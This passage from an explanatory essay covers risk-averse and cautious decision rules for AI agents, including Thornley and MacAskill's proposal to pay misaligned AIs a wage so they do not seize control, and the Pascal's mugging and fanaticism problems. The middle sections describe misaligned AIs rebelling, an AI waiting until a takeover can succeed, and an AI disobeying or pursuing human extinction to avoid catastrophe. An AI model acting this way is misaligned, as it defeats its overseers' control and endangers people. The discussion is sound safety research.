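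Their own agent asks the mentor when every plan has a worst-case value of 0. This works if a competent mentor is available, but the agent might ask any number of times before it needs less help. A purchasing system that makes 400 decisions in a morning could overwhelm the person supervising it. That person would be tempted to approve everything, but the guarantee depends on the mentor's sound judgment.

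Comparing each option with a safe default action inside each model takes less work, and it cancels out any disaster that is equally bad under every option. If the default is contract C, the difference is 0 for every contract in the cyberattack model. For shortage probabilities from 1% to 20%, B is better than C by between 16 and 23.6, while A ranges from 45 better than C to 12 worse. B is never worse than the default and usually better, so the agent signs B. Since the default is fixed in advance, adding another contract can't change how A and B compare.

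A default also gives an agent something to do when a separate check rejects its chosen action. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) shows how to bound the probability that an action causes harm, using the highest estimate among the theories that remain plausible. A system could refuse any action whose bound is too high and fall back on the default. But the set of theories may have to be very large. If the true theory has a prior probability of 1%, being 95% sure of never dropping it means keeping theories with probabilities as low as about one in 2,000. Some of these may predict harm from almost any action, and the system would then refuse nearly all of them. A factory that can renew its old contract could tolerate this, but a drone in flight may have no safe default.

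Data can shrink the set of plausible models. If a machine breaks down on 5% of days and that rate doesn't change, 100 days of records give a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, and 10,000 days reduce it to about 0.4. Cohen and Hutter prove a much more general result, that the leading models eventually predict accurately what will happen under the agent's actual behavior.

The models that the agent still considers plausible need not agree about actions it never takes. The doom model stays plausible however much data the agent collects, because the agent avoids the one event that would refute it. In the mostly safe worlds of Aryal and colleagues' game, the infra-Bayesian agent had a median regret of 39.6, which corresponds to using the worse machine in 99 rounds out of 100, so it gathered almost no evidence that the better machine was safe. Someone else has to supply that evidence,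 such as a mentor who signs with the new supplier first, or developers who test the machine where a failure would do little damage.

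## Expected utility with built-in risk aversion

Planning for the worst plausible model makes an agent cautious by changing its decision rule. A defender of expected utility can keep the rule and put the caution into the utility function, using a curve that flattens as payoffs grow. Each further dollar then adds less utility than the one before. The best-known curve of this kind is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

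where w is the agent's payoff or wealth and α, a positive number, sets how strongly it dislikes risk. Utility is 0 at w = 0, approaches 1 as w grows, and drops ever more steeply as w falls below zero. The certainty equivalent of a gamble X, meaning the sure amount that the agent likes exactly as much, is −(1/α) ln E[e^(−αX)].

Here are the certainty equivalents of the factory's three contracts, in thousands of dollars, at the best-guess probabilities:

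| α per thousand dollars | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost 0 | 73 | 62 | 40 | A |
| 0.01 | 24 | 61 | 40 | B |
| 0.5 | −194 | 36 | 40 | C |

The agent switches from A to B when α reaches about 0.0036 and from B to C at about 0.3. With a very large α it behaves like a maximin agent, because its expected utility depends almost entirely on the worst payoff.

### Paying an AI not to rebel

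Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose this curve as a safety measure in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026). Their proposal concerns AI systems that turn out misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers did not intend. Suppose such an AI wants only to make paperclips. If it starts making them openly, its developers will modify it or shut it down, so it has little to lose by trying to seize control. Developers could give it something to lose by paying it a wage and letting it spend the money largely as it likes.

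If the AI is neutral toward risk and thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe, the developers would have to offer it more than half the universe. An AI with a flattening curve is much cheaper to satisfy. In the main example, α is 0.01 per dollar. Rebellion has a 50% chance of yielding resources worth W dollars, an arbitrarily large amount, and otherwise yields nothing. If the AI cooperates, it thinks there is a 51% chance that humans will honor their offer of x dollars and a 49% chance that they will pay nothing. It prefers to cooperate if

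0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.50 × (1 − e^(−0.01W)).

The right-hand side can't exceed 0.50, however large W is, so it is enough for e^(−0.01x) to be less than 0.01/0.51, or 1/51. This means x must be more than 100 × ln 51 = 393.18, which Thornley and MacAskill round up to $394. In general, if p is the chance of payment and q the chance of a successful rebellion, the payment has to exceed (1/α) × ln(p/(p − q)).

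| Chance of payment | Chance that rebellion succeeds | Payment needed at α = 0.01 | Payment needed at α = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 50% | $393 | $3.93 million |
| 60% | 50% | $179 | $1.79 million |
| 90% | 50% | $81 | $0.81 million |
| 99% | 90% | $240 | $2.40 million |
| 90% | 95% | no payment is enough | no payment is enough |

These are present values. If the AI discounts future payments at 10% a year, $394 equals a wage of about 10 cents a day. Thornley and MacAskill advise paying tens or even thousands of times the minimum, in case developers have misjudged the AI's attitude to risk or its confidence in them. They also recommend paying every running copy, since copies may not care about one another's wages.

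With an α of 0.000001, the AI is almost neutral toward small risks. It is indifferent between $1,000 for certain and a 50% chance of $2,001. Developers could still buy its cooperation for about $1,000 a day, which may be a low price for a highly capable worker. They therefore don't need to set α precisely, since the two values differ by a factor of 10,000 and either would work.

Too much risk aversion causes a different problem. Suppose the AI can either steal $10 with a 99% chance of success or cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. It cooperates when α is 0.01 but steals when α is above about 0.07, because the nearly certain $10 then has higher expected utility than the uncertain $394.

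### Why this curve?

Economists say that an agent with this utility curve has constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA. "Constant" means that the agent's choices don't depend on how much it already has. Adding c dollars to every outcome multiplies each e^(−αw) by the same number, e^(−αc), so the ranking of gambles doesn't change. Adding an independent background gamble doesn't change the ranking either, for the same reason.

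Most curves lack this property. An agent with logarithmic utility refuses an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100 when it owns $150, but accepts when it owns $1,000. Paying such an AI would make it more willing to take risks. A CARA agent with an α of 0.01 refuses the bet however much it owns, so wages do not change how willing it is to rebel. The property also helps with training, because developers can work out which choice to reward without knowing how much the AI thinks it owns or expects to receive.

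The curve's upper limit also matters, because without it some prize would be large enough to tempt the AI to rebel, no matter how poor its chances or how generous its wage.

An AI that prefers a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of everything looks foolish, and a capable one might decide to become less cautious. Thornley and MacAskill reply that such an AI would have none of the usual reasons to change. Because it maximizes expected utility, it satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and is not vulnerable to the usual money pumps.

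It also avoids a long-run argument that applies to many other risk-averse agents. Suppose someone offers an agent 100 independent bets, each with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The agent may dislike each bet on its own but want all 100 together, because the whole set gains $5,000 on average and has only about a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing money. The agent then has a reason to adopt a risk-neutral policy. The same reasoning applies to 100 copies of an AI that each face one bet and care about their combined winnings.

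A CARA agent is unmoved, because for independent gambles

E[e^(−α(X₁ + … + Xₙ))] = E[e^(−αX₁)] × … × E[e^(−αXₙ)],

and the certainty equivalent of the set is therefore the sum of the certainty equivalents. At an α of 0.01, one bet is as bad as losing $36, and 100 bets are as bad as losing $3,554. This makes the agent's caution stable, but it also means turning down an offer that almost any investor would take.

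### Rank-dependent rules

Caution can also come from how an agent weighs probabilities. John Quiggin proposed a rule of this kind in 1982, and the philosopher Lara Buchak defends one in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). The agent orders an option's outcomes from worst, x₁, to best, xₙ. It starts from the utility of the worst and adds each improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well:

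u(x₁) + r(P(x₂ or better)) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(P(xₙ)) × [u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. Setting r(p) = p² discounts less likely improvements more heavily. With payoffs as utilities, the factory's contract A then scores −200 + 0.95² × 220 + 0.8² × 80, or about 50, while B scores 57 and C scores 40. The agent signs B even though it values every dollar equally.

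Thornley and MacAskill object that rank-dependent rules violate the axioms. For example, an agent with r(p) = p² values an even chance of $100 at $25, so it prefers a sure $40. Suppose it must choose between these options before a coin toss that decides whether it gets $100 outright or the option it chose. Choosing the $40 is worth 40 + 0.25 × 60 = $55. Choosing the gamble gives it a three-quarters chance of $100 overall, which is worth 0.5625 × 100 = $56.25, so it chooses the gamble. If it then doesn't win the $100 outright, it would pay up to $15 to swap the gamble for the $40 it could have had for free.

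The long-run argument also applies to this agent.

| Rule | Value of one bet | Value of 100 bets |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | $50 | $5,000 |
| Rank-dependent, r(p) = p² | −$25 | about $4,150 |
| CARA, α = 0.01 | −$36 | −$3,554 |

The rank-dependent agent offers almost no protection against rebellion unless its utilities also level off, though many people would find it the most sensible of the three. Suppose the AI has a 51% chance of being paid if it cooperates and a 50% chance of succeeding if it rebels. With r(p) = p², developers would have to offer it 96% of the universe (0.5²/0.51²), compared with 98% for a risk-neutral AI. The difference is small because the rule makes the AI averse to the risk of ending up with nothing, and that risk is nearly as high if it cooperates (49%) as if it rebels (50%).

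### Does caution learned on small bets carry over?

Some language models are already risk-averse. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng studied 50 models in *AI as Decision-Maker* (2025) and found that training them to be harmless, helpful and honest made them more risk-averse. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score was associated with a 2% to 8% fall in its appetite for risk. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) reports that four frontier models grew more cautious as the stakes rose. It measures caution by the risk premium, which is the discount on a gamble's expected value for its riskiness. For Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the premium rose from about 5% at the lowest stakes to about 15% at $10 million. Two smaller open models stayed close to risk-neutral at all stakes.

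The proposal requires much stronger risk aversion than this. An agent with an α of 0.01 would value an even chance of $10 million at $69, more than 99.99% below its expected value. Developers would have to train the agent to be this risk-averse, and they can afford to offer real money only on small gambles. Thornley and MacAskill suggest having the AI choose between small lotteries, rewarding the choice that fits the utility curve, and paying out the winnings.

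They also propose paying an AI during its ordinary reinforcement learning. Ignoring discounting, an AI that has earned A so far and now receives a reward of r gets

payment = (1/α) × ln(1 / (1 − β × r × e^(αA))),

where β sets the scale. With α at 0.01 and β at 0.1, three successive rewards of 1 bring payments of $10.54, $11.78 and $13.35, each of which adds exactly 0.1 to the AI's utility. Maximizing reward and maximizing the utility of the payments therefore always favor the same behavior. This means that developers need not know what probabilities the AI has in mind. But for the same reason, the training cannot distinguish an AI that cares about its payments from one that cares only about its reward.

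In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested whether caution learned on small gambles extends to enormous ones. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then had it choose between a moderate prize, labeled "Cooperate", and astronomically larger but less likely ones.

| Method | How often the model cooperated at astronomical stakes |
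|---|---|
| No training | 2% |
| Adding a "risk-averse" direction to the model's internal activity | 39% |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Training on worked answers | about 70% |
| The same, with some questions where the best options tie | about 70% |

The effect extended at least partly across 98 orders of magnitude, and Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in four other models. They also trained a reward model, which scores answers instead of giving them, and it rated risk-averse reasoning above the alternatives 99.6% of the time. They conclude that the caution is not yet consistent enough to serve as a failsafe. If a model cooperates 70% of the time and its choices are independent, it has less than a 3% chance of cooperating ten times in a row.

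The tests are also hypothetical and state every probability. In one medium-stakes item, the model is told it has $70,000. The first option has an 86% chance of winning $28,000 and a 14% chance of losing everything. The second has a 78% chance of winning $890,000 and a 22% chance of losing everything. The correct answer is the first, although its expected value is about $665,000 lower. A model can learn to give such answers in a quiz without becoming risk-averse about a real opportunity to seize power.

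Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, trained models using descriptions of risk aversion instead of drilling them in it. They wrote short constitutions with statements such as "I am risk-averse" and the formula for the curve. A copy of the model with the constitution in its instructions served as the teacher, and the student was trained to match it on 960 open-ended situations, none in the test's format. In all four models, describing what kind of agent the model is worked better than giving step-by-step procedures. Adding worked examples usually worsened the results.

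The best students based on two Qwen models chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time on average when the test format changed, for instance when the decision was hidden inside a larger task or words like "likely" replaced numbers. Models trained on the benchmark itself chose correctly 46% to 57% of the time. However, picking the best of twelve constitutions inflates the new method's scores, and the older methods did as well or better on two Gemma models. The larger Gemma student was too cautious on every question that tested whether it had learned the right degree of caution.

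The training's one consistent side effect was that all four models became more inclined to prefer immediate rewards. An AI that discounted the future at 50% a year instead of 10% would need a daily wage about five times as high, which is still cheap. But the change shows that training an attitude to risk can alter other preferences. Thornley and MacAskill had raised this possibility, noting that a model trained to avoid gambles might take on the wider personality of someone timid or easily satisfied.

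### When payment is not enough

The most obvious limit, shown in the last row of the payment table, is that an AI surer of winning than of being paid will rebel at any wage. Thornley and MacAskill accept this but argue that less powerful AIs will come first, including earlier versions of the same AI during training. Those AIs will know that an apparent opportunity to rebel might be a test and that monitors may be watching. If developers have a long record of paying small sums, an AI could be very confident of being paid. A guaranteed $800 has a utility of 0.9997, so it would deter any rebellion with less than a 99.97% chance of success.

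Critics add that a patient AI may take its wages until it is strong enough to rebel successfully. A risk-neutral AI might rebel earlier and fail, which would at least give people a clear warning. The reply is that waiting for a failed rebellion means accepting some chance that it succeeds, and that developers can get a warning more safely by giving the AI some money to spend freely and seeing what it buys. They can also pay it to find security flaws, monitor other AIs and help align its successors.

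I find that a serious answer is available only if the purchased work is good, and alignment research is hard to check.

Developers could promise to pay a bonus later, once they can judge the work. If the AI expects to wait five years, the $394 in the main example becomes about $633.

Other objections arise from how steep the curve is below zero. Suppose an AI values blue paperclips and hates red ones equally, with an α of 0.01 per paperclip. A 1 in 100 million chance of 2,000 red paperclips then outweighs a near-certainty of any number of blue ones, because e^20 is about 485 million. Such an AI might seize control to prevent a catastrophe.

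Thornley and MacAskill answer that the AI would care almost as much about making a catastrophe less bad as about preventing it. In their example, there is a 20% chance of 2,000 red paperclips, which only a successful rebellion would prevent. Rebelling cuts that chance to 10%. Cooperating leaves it at 20%, but this includes a 10.2% chance that the AI also gets paid and makes 394 blue paperclips. The AI cooperates because the chance of a catastrophe with nothing to offset it is then 9.8%, compared with 10% if it rebels.

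They reply similarly to the worry that an AI would seize control to make the future more predictable. If a successful rebellion yields 1,000 paperclips, allowing for any amount of unpredictability elsewhere raises the necessary payment only from 392.95 to 393.18 paperclips' worth.

Fear of catastrophe could also make an AI disobey. An AI that valued only human welfare might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly do great good, because it slightly raised the risk of a hellish future. It might even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out such a future. Payment helps here too, but less. If the AI is 50% sure that it could receive and spend its wage in the worlds where the catastrophe happens, it will tolerate an instruction that doubles the risk. If it is 90% sure, it will tolerate a tenfold increase, and if it is 99.9% sure, a thousandfold one.

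When the initial risk is tiny, an ordinary instruction might multiply it by more than that. A severe catastrophe could also stop the payments, unless the AI had already spent them. Thornley and MacAskill concede that the problem is not fully solved and advise against combining this curve with the goal of maximizing welfare without constraints. They think the curve better suits an AI that follows instructions within set limits and ranks a flagrant violation of those limits as the worst outcome.

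### Whose attitude to risk?

All of this concerns the AI's attitude to risk with its own resources. The factory's agent also takes risks with the owner's money, and its attitude to those risks can differ. Thornley and MacAskill compare the AI to a hedge fund trader who is careful with personal savings but whose bonuses encourage them to be nearly risk-neutral with the fund's money.

Rethink Priorities' *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, by Hayley Clatterbuck, Clinton Castro and Arvo Muñoz Morán, discusses what attitude to risk an agent should take with its owner's money. It proposes two models of the relationship between an agent and its user. A proxy agent acts in the user's place and so should share the user's attitude to risk. An off-the-shelf tool has an attitude to risk that its developers have set and that the user accepts by choosing the product.

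A proxy has to find out the user's attitude to risk. Suppose the factory's owner is indifferent between a sure saving of $45,000 and an even chance of saving $100,000. That implies an α of about 0.004 per thousand dollars, and the agent should sign contract B. If the owner had said $48,000, α would be about 0.0016, and the agent should buy at the market price. Few people could answer that question to within $3,000. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare three ways to calibrate an agent (imitation, prompting and models of the user's preferences) and argue that some methods of eliciting risk attitudes are much more reliable than others.

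A tool with one built-in risk setting avoids the need to interview the owner, but the same setting will not suit both a factory with large cash reserves and one with a loan to repay. Developers also have a stake in the setting, because a reckless agent can expose them to legal, reputational and moral liability. A reasonable compromise is to let users adjust the agent's risk attitude within limits developers set, and to have the agent ask the owner when a small change in α would change its choice of contract.

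### Unknown probabilities

Like robust satisficing, this design leaves an agent little to gain from an exceptionally good result. At an α of 0.01 per dollar, the first $394 raises utility from 0 to 0.98, and all further gains together add less than 0.02. Unlike a count of acceptable scenarios, utility also depends on the size of a loss.

But the curve doesn't tell an agent how to choose when it doesn't know the probabilities. With α at 0.01 per thousand dollars, the factory's agent prefers B once the probability of a severe shortage passes about 1.4%, compared with about 9% for a risk-neutral agent. If the evidence allows anything from 1% to 20%, an agent whose best guess is 1% will still buy at the market price, however weak the evidence for that guess. The payment needed to get a misaligned AI to cooperate also depends on its guesses. An AI that estimates a 51% chance of being paid and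 a 50% chance of winning will cooperate for $394, but if it swaps those two estimates, no offer will be enough.

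## Very unlikely hypotheses with enormous stakes

Most of the cautious designs so far have signed contract B, whatever their reasons. They disagree when a hypothesis is almost certainly false but would matter enormously if true. An expected value maximizer multiplies the stakes by the probability, so large enough stakes can outweigh any improbability. An agent that counts acceptable scenarios ignores the size of the stakes, and its choice depends on whether the hypothesis is on its list.

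### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are Donald Knuth's notation for very large numbers, in which 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion. The next number, 3↑↑↑3, is a tower of exponents with that many 3s, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger.

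The threat exploits a common way of setting starting probabilities, or priors. Solomonoff induction, a mathematical version of Occam's razor, gives a hypothesis a prior of roughly 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the prior, but a few extra bits can describe an immensely larger number, so the possible stakes grow much faster than the priors shrink.

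Most people would dismiss the stranger's threat. Yudkowsky worries about an AI that would do the multiplication and act on it, because nothing else in its program would reject the answer. One reply is that the possibilities cancel out, since the stranger might be just as likely to kill people if paid. But this works only if they cancel exactly. If refusing is even slightly more likely to lead to the deaths than paying, that difference in probability multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3 outweighs the payment.

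*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) replaces the threat with a promise. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and offers to come back the next day with many times its value. Pascal gives a tenfold repayment a 1 in 1,000 chance but a 2,000-fold repayment a much lower one, because he doubts the mugger has that much money. The mugger then claims to have magic powers and offers 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life instead. Pascal gives him a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of delivering. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so his expected gain is 100 − 1 = 99 days, and he hands the wallet over. Every quantity in the story is finite, but the argument needs Pascal's utility to be unbounded and proportional to the number of happy days.

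### When expected utility has no value

An agent with unbounded utility can be in trouble even if it never meets a mugger. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considers an agent that gives a positive probability to every computable environment that fits its observations, meaning every environment whose behavior a program could generate. The expected utility of an action k is then an infinite sum,

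EU(k) = Σ p(f) × U(f(k)),

where f is a possible environment, p(f) is its probability, and f(k) is what the agent would observe after taking the action. Such a sum can settle on a value only if its terms shrink toward zero. De Blanc proves that if U is computable and unbounded, infinitely many terms have a size of at least 1. The proof has three steps:

- List all programs in order, and let B(x) be the largest number that any of the first x programs outputs when given k. No computable function can stay above B forever. If one did, somebody could write a program that outputs more than B allows at that program's own place in the list.
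- For each program that gives an output, construct an environment that matches everything the agent has seen and then yields a utility at least as large in size as that output.
- De Blanc assumes that a computable function sets a positive minimum for each environment's probability, so these probabilities can shrink only at a computable rate. The utilities grow as fast as B, which overtakes any computable rate infinitely often. Each time it does, probability times utility is at least 1.

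The agent therefore cannot compare paying with refusing, or even contract A with contract B. More evidence doesn't help, because infinitely many of these environments fit any finite set of observations.

De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extends the result to agents that act repeatedly. The expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined if utility has no upper limit, and minus infinity or undefined if it has no lower limit. An agent could avoid this by considering fewer hypotheses or by having utilities that no program can compute, but de Blanc suggests that bounded utility may be the simplest solution.

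Later work on such agents is consistent with this limit. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) generalize AIXI, Hutter's idealized agent with a universal prior, from maximizing rewards to maximizing other utility functions. They prove that an optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous. Every continuous utility function is bounded in their setting, because the sets of actions and observations are finite.

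*Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) keeps unbounded utilities and gives gambles with divergent expected values infinite values that an agent can compare. The St Petersburg gamble, for example, pays 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. In this system, a 50% chance of playing the gamble is worth half as much as the gamble, whereas the standard theory gives both the same infinite value. But any ordinary positive probability of eternity in heaven would still outweigh every finite good.

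De Blanc's theorem matters more for an agent that keeps generating new hypotheses than for a factory agent with five scenarios. The first agent's estimates of expected value may never converge, while the second only has to add up five terms.

### One threat under every rule

Suppose the factory's agent has signed contract B, which saves 70, 60, 50 or 30 thousand dollars depending on the scenario, with an expected value of 62 thousand. A stranger demands 5 thousand dollars and threatens to cause a loss of 10¹⁵ thousand dollars if the agent refuses. The agent thinks refusing would lead to this loss with probability 10⁻⁹, and is sure that paying would prevent it.

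The expected loss from refusing is 10⁻⁹ × 10¹⁵ = 1 million, so an expected value maximizer would pay any amount up to 1 million.

To count scenarios, the agent needs a payoff for B in the threat scenario. If it uses B's average, it gets 57 there by paying and loses about 10¹⁵ by refusing. With a threshold of 50, refusing is good enough in scenarios 1, 2 and 3. Paying is good enough in scenarios 1 and 2 and in the threat scenario, but not in scenario 3, where it lowers the payoff to 45. Each option is therefore good enough in three of the five scenarios.

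| Rule | Threat included | Threat left out |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Pays (57 against −999,938) | Refuses (62 against 57) |
| Maximin | Pays (worst payoff 25 against about −10¹⁵) | Refuses (30 against 25) |
| Minimax regret | Pays (largest regret 5 against about 10¹⁵) | Refuses (0 against 5) |
| Scenarios with a payoff of at least 50 | Tie (3 of 5 each) | Refuses (3 of 4 against 2 of 4) |
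| Info-gap, expected payoff of at least 50 | Pays (refusing fails at the best estimate) | Refuses (tolerates an error of 30 points against 17.5) |
| Fragility, target of 50 | Pays (refusing misses the target at the estimate) | Refuses (0.16 against 0.26) |

The size of the threatened loss doesn't affect the count of scenarios, so the options would still tie if the stranger threatened a loss of 10¹⁰⁰, or only 100. They would also tie if the threat had a 50% chance of being real, a result that is much harder to defend. The tie depends on the threshold, since the agent pays at a threshold of 40 or 55 and refuses at 60.

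The size of the stakes matters again if the agent counts priors instead of scenarios. Suppose it requires an expected payoff of at least 50, and its priors put the chance of a severe shortage anywhere from 1% to 20%. If it pays, its expected payoff is between 51 and 58.6, so it always meets the requirement. If it refuses, it meets the requirement only on priors that give the threat a probability below roughly 10⁻¹⁴. An agent with any prior above that threshold will therefore pay. Robust satisficing ignores enormous stakes only when it counts scenarios, and then its decision depends on which scenarios someone chose to list.

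A quantilizer is protected instead by a limit on how often it will pay, whatever the stranger threatens. If human buyers would pay such a stranger once in 10,000 encounters, a 0.1-quantilizer will pay at most once in 1,000.

### The argument for fanaticism

Assumptions much weaker than expected value maximization lead to similar results. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives 10 years with a probability of 99.9%. He then offers 100 years at 99.9% of that probability, and so on. Every exchange looks favorable. After about 20,700 of them, the chance of getting anything is below the stranger's one in a billion. After 50,000, it is less than 1 in 10²¹, so the person will almost certainly die that night.

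Wilkinson (2022), in *In defence of fanaticism*, uses this reasoning to argue for fanaticism, the view that any sure good is worse than some tiny chance of a sufficiently larger good:

- A large enough increase in a payoff can always make up for a very slight fall in its probability, such as multiplying it by 0.999999. Wilkinson calls this Minimal Tradeoffs.
- Saving some huge number of lives with probability 0.999999 is therefore better than saving one life for certain. Saving some even larger number with probability 0.999999² is better again.
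- Enough of these steps bring the probability below any level, however small.
- By transitivity, the last option is better than the first.

An agent must reject Minimal Tradeoffs or accept fanaticism unless it gives up transitivity, which would expose it to money pumps. Beckstead and Thomas call an agent timid if it sometimes passes up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk, and reckless if it accepts the whole series of exchanges.

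A robust satisficer is timid. With a threshold of 10 years, it makes the first exchange and then stops, because every later ticket wins in fewer scenarios. It would refuse to swap a 99.9% chance of 10 years for a 99.8% chance of a million years.

Recklessness also causes problems. Beckstead and Thomas construct a gamble, modeled on the St Petersburg gamble, that a reckless agent prefers to each of its possible outcomes, so whatever the agent wins, it would rather have another gamble of the same kind. With a few further assumptions, a reckless agent also prefers any chance of an infinite payoff to any finite good. Giving weight to several theories of value may not help, because under the standard way of combining them, an agent with any confidence in a reckless theory becomes reckless.

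Tarsney (2023) argues in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that the intuitions against fanaticism are untenable in full generality. Designers can still choose which of these intuitions to give up, and the usual ways of avoiding fanaticism require giving up different ones.

### Bounding utility above and below

If utility has an upper limit, one of the devil's exchanges must eventually be bad, because near the limit ten times as many years add almost no utility. An upper limit also lets the agent refuse Bostrom's mugger, who promises a gain. It doesn't help against the stranger, who threatens a loss, because it doesn't limit how bad a loss can be.

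The curve with constant absolute risk aversion, 1 − e^(−αw), is bounded above but not below. With α at 0.01 per thousand dollars, paying 5 costs an agent that starts at zero about 0.05 in utility. A promise with a one-in-a-billion chance of being kept can add only about a billionth, however much the mugger offers, so the agent refuses. For a threatened loss of L at the same probability, the agent pays if

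10⁻⁹ × (e^(0.01L) − 1) > e^(0.05) − 1,

which is true once L exceeds about 1,775. A one-in-a-billion threat to cost the factory $1.8 million is therefore enough to extract $5,000. A risk-neutral agent would refuse until the threatened loss reached $5 trillion. The curve that makes an AI cheap to pay also makes it cheap to threaten.

A lower limit fixes this but makes the agent reckless about disasters. Suppose all losses beyond 1,000 count as 1,000. The agent then prefers a 90% chance of losing a billion to a certain loss of 950, because it values the gamble at −900. Beckstead and Thomas consider this risk-seeking especially implausible, since each further year of suffering does not seem to matter less than the one before.

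An upper limit on value can also make the agent too cautious. In one of their examples, 10¹⁰ years of happy life already have a value extremely close to the limit. If a coin lands heads, option A gives 10¹⁰ years of happy life and option B gives 10⁸⁰. If it lands tails, A gives an hour of misery and B gives an hour and one second. The agent chooses A because B's extra happy years add less value than the extra second of misery takes away.

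Bounded utility can make an agent's choices depend on things it can't affect. If a great many good lives already exist in distant galaxies, the world's value may be near the limit, and helping people here then hardly counts. Wilkinson similarly points out that the agent might need to know how well the ancient Egyptians lived before deciding whether to take a risk today. The only expected utility maximizers that ignore such fixed facts are those with constant absolute risk aversion, whose utility functions are exponential or linear. Neither kind of function is bounded both above and below.

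These objections have much more force for an agent that values the whole world's welfare than for one that buys electricity. Wilkinson objects to theories that rank two gambles one way and reverse the ranking when every payoff is multiplied by the same number, but accepts that such reversals are reasonable for money. Razdan, in *Bounding the Long Tail*, complains that adopting a limit for convenience means changing the utility function to fit the decision theory. That is a fair criticism of a theory of rationality, but developers choosing a machine's utility function may reasonably choose a convenient one.

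### Ignoring small probabilities

In 1714, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed treating very small probabilities as zero. With a cutoff of one in a million, the factory's agent ignores the stranger. But if each outcome specifies the price of power in every hour of next year, every outcome falls below the cutoff, so the agent would ignore them all.

Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version that discounts the tails. The agent ignores the best and worst outcomes, up to a set probability at each end, except to break ties. Dividing an outcome into finer versions therefore makes no difference. However, the agent is extremely sensitive to probabilities near the cutoff. It will not prefer a chance of creating 10⁸⁰ good lives that is slightly below the cutoff to a chance of creating one good life that is slightly above it. Agents with bounded utility avoid this abrupt change.

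Somebody also has to choose the cutoff. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, a 2015 forum post, looks for a principled definition and concedes that some arbitrariness remains. Razdan proposes the probability that the agent's own reasoning has failed, for instance because of a hardware fault, corrupted software or deception. For a well-designed system, this might be 10⁻¹⁰ or less. The factory's agent would still pay at that cutoff, because it gives the threat a higher probability, 10⁻⁹. Razdan lets developers set the cutoff higher, but how much higher is again a matter of judgment. Oddly, making the agent more reliable also lowers the cutoff, so it has to take more strangers' threats into account.

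Evidence can raise a hypothesis from below this cutoff to above it, although Razdan argues that it cannot, because a malfunction would explain the same evidence. Before an agent opens an envelope containing a random 20-digit number, the probability of any particular number is 10⁻²⁰. If several independent sensors then read the same number, the agent should believe them, because a malfunction could have produced any number and was very unlikely to produce this one. An agent should therefore apply a cutoff to its probabilities after it has looked at the evidence, and never delete a hypothesis permanently.

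The philosopher Bradley Monton also defends cutoffs, arguing that people live only once and will not face enough long shots for the gains to average out. Wilkinson replies that many people make such choices, so the gains can average out across them. This reply applies well to AI agents, since one system may have thousands of copies. If the case for a cutoff depends on how rarely an agent faces a given risk, a widely used system needs a much lower cutoff than a person does.

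### Making large claims less probable

Pascal's doubts about a 2,000-fold repayment suggest another solution, which is to lower a claim's probability as its stakes rise. Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* credits the economist Robin Hanson with a version called the leverage penalty, based on the idea that very few people can be in a position to decide the fate of an enormous number of people. If the probability of a threatened loss of L can never exceed 1/L, the expected loss is at most 1, so the factory's agent never gives up 5 to prevent it.

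Yudkowsky objects that the penalty could apply to hypotheses probable enough to take seriously. For example, it would cap the probability of an explosion that costs 1 million at one in a million, even if engineering records support an estimate of one in 10,000. Developers could apply the penalty only to the starting probability and let evidence raise it, but the agent would then need unusually strong evidence for the dangers that matter most.

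A penalty of this kind also has to break one of de Blanc's conditions. His theorem requires every hypothesis's probability to have a minimum that the agent can compute without knowing whether the program that defines the hypothesis ever gives an answer. A penalty based on the stakes can't satisfy this in general, because finding the stakes means running the program. In a forum discussion titled *Can you find any reason why this is not a counterexample?*, one participant calls the requirement a "weird constraint". Dropping the requirement is a reasonable way to avoid the theorem, but the agent's prior is then no longer based on simplicity alone.

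Yudkowsky also considers penalizing hypotheses that need a lot of computation. That would weaken the stranger's threat, since simulating 3↑↑↑↑3 people takes an enormous amount. But it would also favor the hypothesis that the galaxies are lights painted on a backdrop, because a backdrop takes less computation to simulate than real galaxies.

### Is "plausible" a cutoff in disguise?

Users of Robust Decision Making look for plans that do well across plausible futures, which sometimes lets them avoid deciding how small a probability is too small to consider. Mogensen and Thorstad describe a climate study in which Robalino and Lempert limited one measure of how energy costs affect economic growth to between 0 and 0.1. They could check whether a combination of parameters fit such limits without estimating how likely it was.

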